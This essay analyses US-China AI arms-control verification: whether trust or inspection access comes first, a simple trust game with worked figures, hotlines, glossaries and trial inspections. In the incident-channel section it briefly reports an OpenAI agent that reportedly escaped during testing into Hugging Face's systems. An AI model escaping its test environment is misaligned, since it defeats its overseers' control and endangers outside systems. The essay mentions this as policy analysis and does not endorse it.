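Many technical researchers think that rivals don't need goodwill as long as they can check each other's claims. Amodo, the engineering firm building a pilot inspection system, argues that verification could let the United States and China slow AI development together without naively trusting each other. The firm has an obvious interest in such agreements, but its argument still deserves an answer.

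States wouldn't have to open their AI systems in general. They would agree on a few narrow claims, and engineers would build a check for each one. Amodo gives three examples of such claims:

- certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones;
- the model running on those chips is the one that passed agreed tests;
- a training run uses the agreed code and data.

Each check would show whether the claim is true without revealing the weights, the training data or the customers' data. For the use rule, which requires a human to approve each major operation, a comparable claim might be that a drone can release a weapon only on a signed command from an operator's console. A state that expects its rival to lie could still accept the result of such a check, because the result wouldn't depend on the rival's word.

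Researchers also have a practical reason not to wait for trust. Leaders may suddenly want an agreement, for example after an accident, but the equipment to verify one takes years to develop and test. Building it early wastes some money if no agreement follows, but if the opportunity comes before it is built, leaders can only sign promises they can't verify. Amodo therefore describes its goal as giving governments options.

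The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest and that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues. Both fear that AI could draw them into a war neither intends.

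### The case for trust first

The IPG-Journal article of April 2026 acknowledges that algorithms and data sets are hard to verify, but argues that political obstacles matter more. Many people once also doubted that anyone could credibly verify nuclear arsenals. The inspections under New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, came after decades of negotiation, communication and trust-building. Even then, each country opened only part of its arsenal, and other nuclear powers still refuse such inspections.

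Cybersecurity may be the article's best example. Governments could set up independent laboratories to test critical infrastructure and keep shared databases of viruses and software flaws, but they haven't done so. The article attributes this to the great powers' distrust of each other and their conflicting interests. If that is right, governments need more than the technology to put such measures into practice.

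The article also disputes the idea that nuclear technology was easier to control because its military and civilian uses are naturally distinct. States spent half a century drawing that distinction, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections of civilian plants and export controls. Military and civilian AI may look inseparable today partly because governments have done little to separate them. According to the article, the biggest problem is that states haven't agreed on which uses of AI are unacceptable.

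This argument treats several obstacles as one. Governments can trust each other and still not want a limit, or want one and disagree about what it should cover. New START also doesn't clearly support putting trust first, because about twenty years of mutual inspections came before it. That access may have helped build the trust that the article credits for the treaty.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the more limited claim that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) discusses how the two governments could stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Experts from both countries already discuss the technical side, so Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. One suggestion is to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just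 before a meeting.

Events since then suggest that the minimum level of confidence can be quite low. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times. Three days later, Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen and reached their understanding on human control. But that understanding required very little confidence because nobody can check whether either side keeps it, and inspections would require more.

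Advocates of confidence-building measures would start with steps that reduce suspicion without limiting weapons, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They cite a 2020 paper in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues proposed that leading AI countries use confidence-building measures to be more open about their military research. Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre later suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. These steps require little trust that the other side will show restraint, and a navy can announce where it will test a drone boat without showing anyone the software.

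### What each side can reply

Those who put trust first can reply that a check settles nothing until two governments have agreed on what a claim means, whose equipment to use, and what happens when a check fails. A government that expects bad faith may never start negotiating. Confidential equipment also requires governments to trust the device instead of the inspectors, and China has almost no specialists who could tell its leaders whether a device is safe.

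Those who put access first can reply that political will depends partly on which verification methods engineers can offer. A leader whose only choices are a promise no one can check and letting a rival inspect the country's weapons may refuse both. To outsiders this would look like a lack of will, but the same leader might have accepted a narrower check if one had existed.

They can also ask where the trust is supposed to come from. A government that plans to cheat can attend conferences, sign statements and answer a hotline just as an honest one would, so years of friendly contact may reveal very little about its plans. Judging this reply requires knowing when a rival's cooperation is evidence of its intentions.

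### How much trust is enough?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when states can build trust by taking risks. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return the other side's cooperation than exploit it. Trusting a state means believing that it is trustworthy. In *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, Van Milders starts from Kydd's definition and asks whether states can cooperate without trusting each other.

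A small game based on Kydd's account gives a partial answer. State A has to decide whether to open its military AI to inspectors from state B. If B is honest, it also opens and uses its inspections only to check compliance. If B is dishonest, it stays closed and exploits whatever it learns. A's payoffs, in invented units, are:

| | B is honest | B is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | 3 | −*L* |
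| A stays closed | 2 | 0 |

A benefits most when both sides open, because this produces a limit that both can check. If A stays closed while B opens, A learns about B and keeps its own secrets, but has no lasting agreement. *L* is what A loses when B exploits A's openness.

Let *p* be the chance that B is honest. A can expect 3*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) from opening and 2*p* from staying closed, so opening is worthwhile if

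*p* ≥ *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

A has to be at least 80 percent sure that B is honest when *L* is 4, but only 50 percent sure when *L* is 1. Unless *L* is zero, A needs some trust before it grants access, and the amount depends on how much damage B could do with what it sees. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether trust must come before access without specifying the kind of access.

Confidential checks help by reducing *L*. Suppose handing over source code and logs would expose A to a loss of 4, while a computer in a locked room that reports only pass or fail would expose it to a loss of 1. With the computer, A needs to be only 50 percent sure of B, rather than 80 percent. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the computer leaks everything, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and A needs to be about 57 percent sure of B, which is still well below 80 percent.

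Small first steps are less straightforward, because a smaller step also brings a smaller benefit. The 1 in the formula is the benefit to A of opening to an honest rival instead of staying closed, or 3 − 2. More generally, the trust required is

loss ÷ (loss + benefit).

Halving both the loss and the benefit leaves the required trust at 80 percent, since 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. A first step lowers the trust required only if it cuts the loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. Opening a type of drone that A is about to retire to inspection might do this, because the drone's secrets would soon be worthless. If the loss fell from 4 to 0.1 and the benefit from 1 to 0.2, A would need to be only 33 percent sure.

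### When cooperation proves something

A first step can also change A's opinion of B. Suppose A thinks B is 50 percent likely to be honest, and the two agree on a trial inspection. If an honest state would go through with it 90 percent of the time and a dishonest one 30 percent, then a completed trial raises A's estimate to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

Another trial with the same odds would raise A's estimate to 90 percent, above the 80 percent A needs when *L* is 4. But if a dishonest state would go through with each trial 80 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 53 percent after one trial and 56 percent after two.

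The trial therefore has to be something that a dishonest state would hesitate to do. This is close to Kydd's central result, that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A toast at a summit carries the same risk for both kinds of state, but letting inspectors pick any drone in the hangar is much riskier for a state if some of its drones have a hidden autonomous mode.

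Scholars disagree about how often such signals work. Some argue that states have to assume the worst about each other. Others argue that peaceful states can always find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but is not too risky to send. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and found strong evidence that signals changed people's behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. The result is encouraging, though people in a laboratory risk far less than a defence ministry does.

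*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* uses a model to show that strict reciprocity, the step-for-step matching that diplomats often recommend, gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate too. A state that practises it therefore gets more cooperation now but learns less about its rival's intentions. This does little harm while a treaty's checks are working, because a hostile state is still complying. It becomes dangerous if the other side takes that compliance as a reason to show the hostile state something more valuable.

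### What the game leaves out

An honest rival may stay closed because it is afraid too. Suppose an honest B opens only half the time, and A neither gains nor loses by opening to an honest B that stays closed. With *L* at 4, the trust A needs to open rises from 80 to 89 percent. Two honest states could stay closed for years because each correctly suspects that the other is afraid.

The payoffs also depend on A wanting the agreement. If A is far ahead and mutual opening is worth only 1.5 to it, A does better by staying closed, however much it trusts B, so B would have to offer something other than reassurance.

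States may also have different amounts to lose. If *L* were 4 for the United States and 1 for China, China could reasonably open when it was 50 percent sure, while the United States would wait until it was 80 percent sure. Chinese officials might take the American hesitation for bad faith, even if both governments were honest.

In the game, an "honest" rival can be trusted both to keep the agreed limit and not to spy, but a real rival may keep the limit perfectly and spy on every visit. A's estimate of B also applies only to the present government, and a later one would inherit everything that B's inspectors had learned. Because a state can't take back what inspectors already know, even if it stops admitting them, it has a good reason to show them less even when relations are friendly.

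### Talks and alarm lines

In late 2026, the United States and China have several modest steps under way or under discussion. A step provides evidence about the other side's conduct only if its result would probably look different if that side were cheating. Most of these steps do not meet that standard, though some are worth taking for other reasons.

The United States and China held their previous official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls them "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of the new talks took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, and the governments scheduled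 the next round for 27 November.

Putting AI in the trade talks brings it to the attention of powerful officials, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and minerals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to also use the September round of talks to explore how they might slow the most advanced AI development. A slowdown would need verification, but so far each government learns from the talks only what the other is willing to say.

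In September, the White House also announced a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

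Xiao describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. Nobody has said whether the United States would have to report such an incident to China. Without a rule, China could infer nothing from American silence. If the two governments agreed on a list of incidents that each must report, and one discovered that the other had withheld one, that would be evidence of bad faith. They could also attach a hash of the relevant logs to each report, so that nobody could rewrite the records undetected before an investigation.

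The channel could still prevent a disaster even if it produced no evidence of compliance. BOL News describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack. A quick call might stop the second country from retaliating. But the second country would have to believe the caller, and an attacker would also say it was an accident.

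Governments can also cut off communication. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, CBS News reports, and officials from both defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss the subject.

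An older arrangement between the two militaries goes a little further. Each year they review how they have carried out agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, most recently in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). When two warships pass too close, both crews see it, so each side can compare the other's account with its own records. A similar review for AI would work for drones that meet at sea, but not for approvals inside a command post, where only one side has witnesses.

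### Definitions from unofficial talks

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants are experts and former officials, so they can explore ideas that their governments can disown. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* reports that the results so far include parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, though that doesn't show that the experts persuaded them.

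A glossary reveals nothing about what either army does, but inspectors need definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides see different risks. Experts from each country could do the same for the Shenzhen understanding by separately marking which of twenty invented operations they consider major. Comparing the two lists would show whether the governments had promised the same thing.

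Members of both delegations published new proposals in September 2026. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, BOL News reports. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar rules, as well as a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Jiang argues that without a shared definition, each country could claim to keep humans in control while leaving very different decisions to machines.

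Neither government has adopted the proposals. The limit on cyberattacks would be among the hardest to verify. The victim of an attack may not know which country was responsible, let alone whether a person or a program started it, so finding out would require the attacker's own logs.

### Joint tests and trial inspections

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* had proposed a similar exchange that included methods of red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

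Exchanging methods is still only communication, because a state can describe an excellent test that it never runs. The two countries would learn more by running the same test on the same model. They could begin with one whose weights a Chinese company has already published, since *L* would be close to zero. If their results differed, they could find out why before anything depended on the answer. They would learn whether they can agree on a measurement, but nothing about either country's armed forces. To learn about those, they would have to test a model that one of the two militaries uses, probably in a locked room.

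Some evidence may come from steps that a country takes for its own reasons. American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The companies didn't do this to impress Beijing, so Chinese officials have less reason to dismiss it as staged. But the auditors won't examine military units, and Beijing would have to believe auditors whom the companies pay.

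The pilots at Amodo and the start-up Lucid Computing can show whether a tap or sensor catches a simulated cheat, but not whether any state is cheating. The American and Chinese governments could extend this work without opening a military site by having each country's engineers try to defeat the other's devices, and publishing the failures. Both sides would then know more about what the devices leak, the part of trust in restraint that engineers can address.

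A trial inspection of a type of drone being retired would produce direct evidence about conduct, but how much it proved would depend on the rules. If the host chose the drone and had a month to prepare it, an honest state and a cheat would both pass. If the inspectors chose it on arrival from every drone of that type at the base, a cheat would have more reason to refuse. But a refusal would not prove cheating, since an honest state might also refuse, to protect its secrets.
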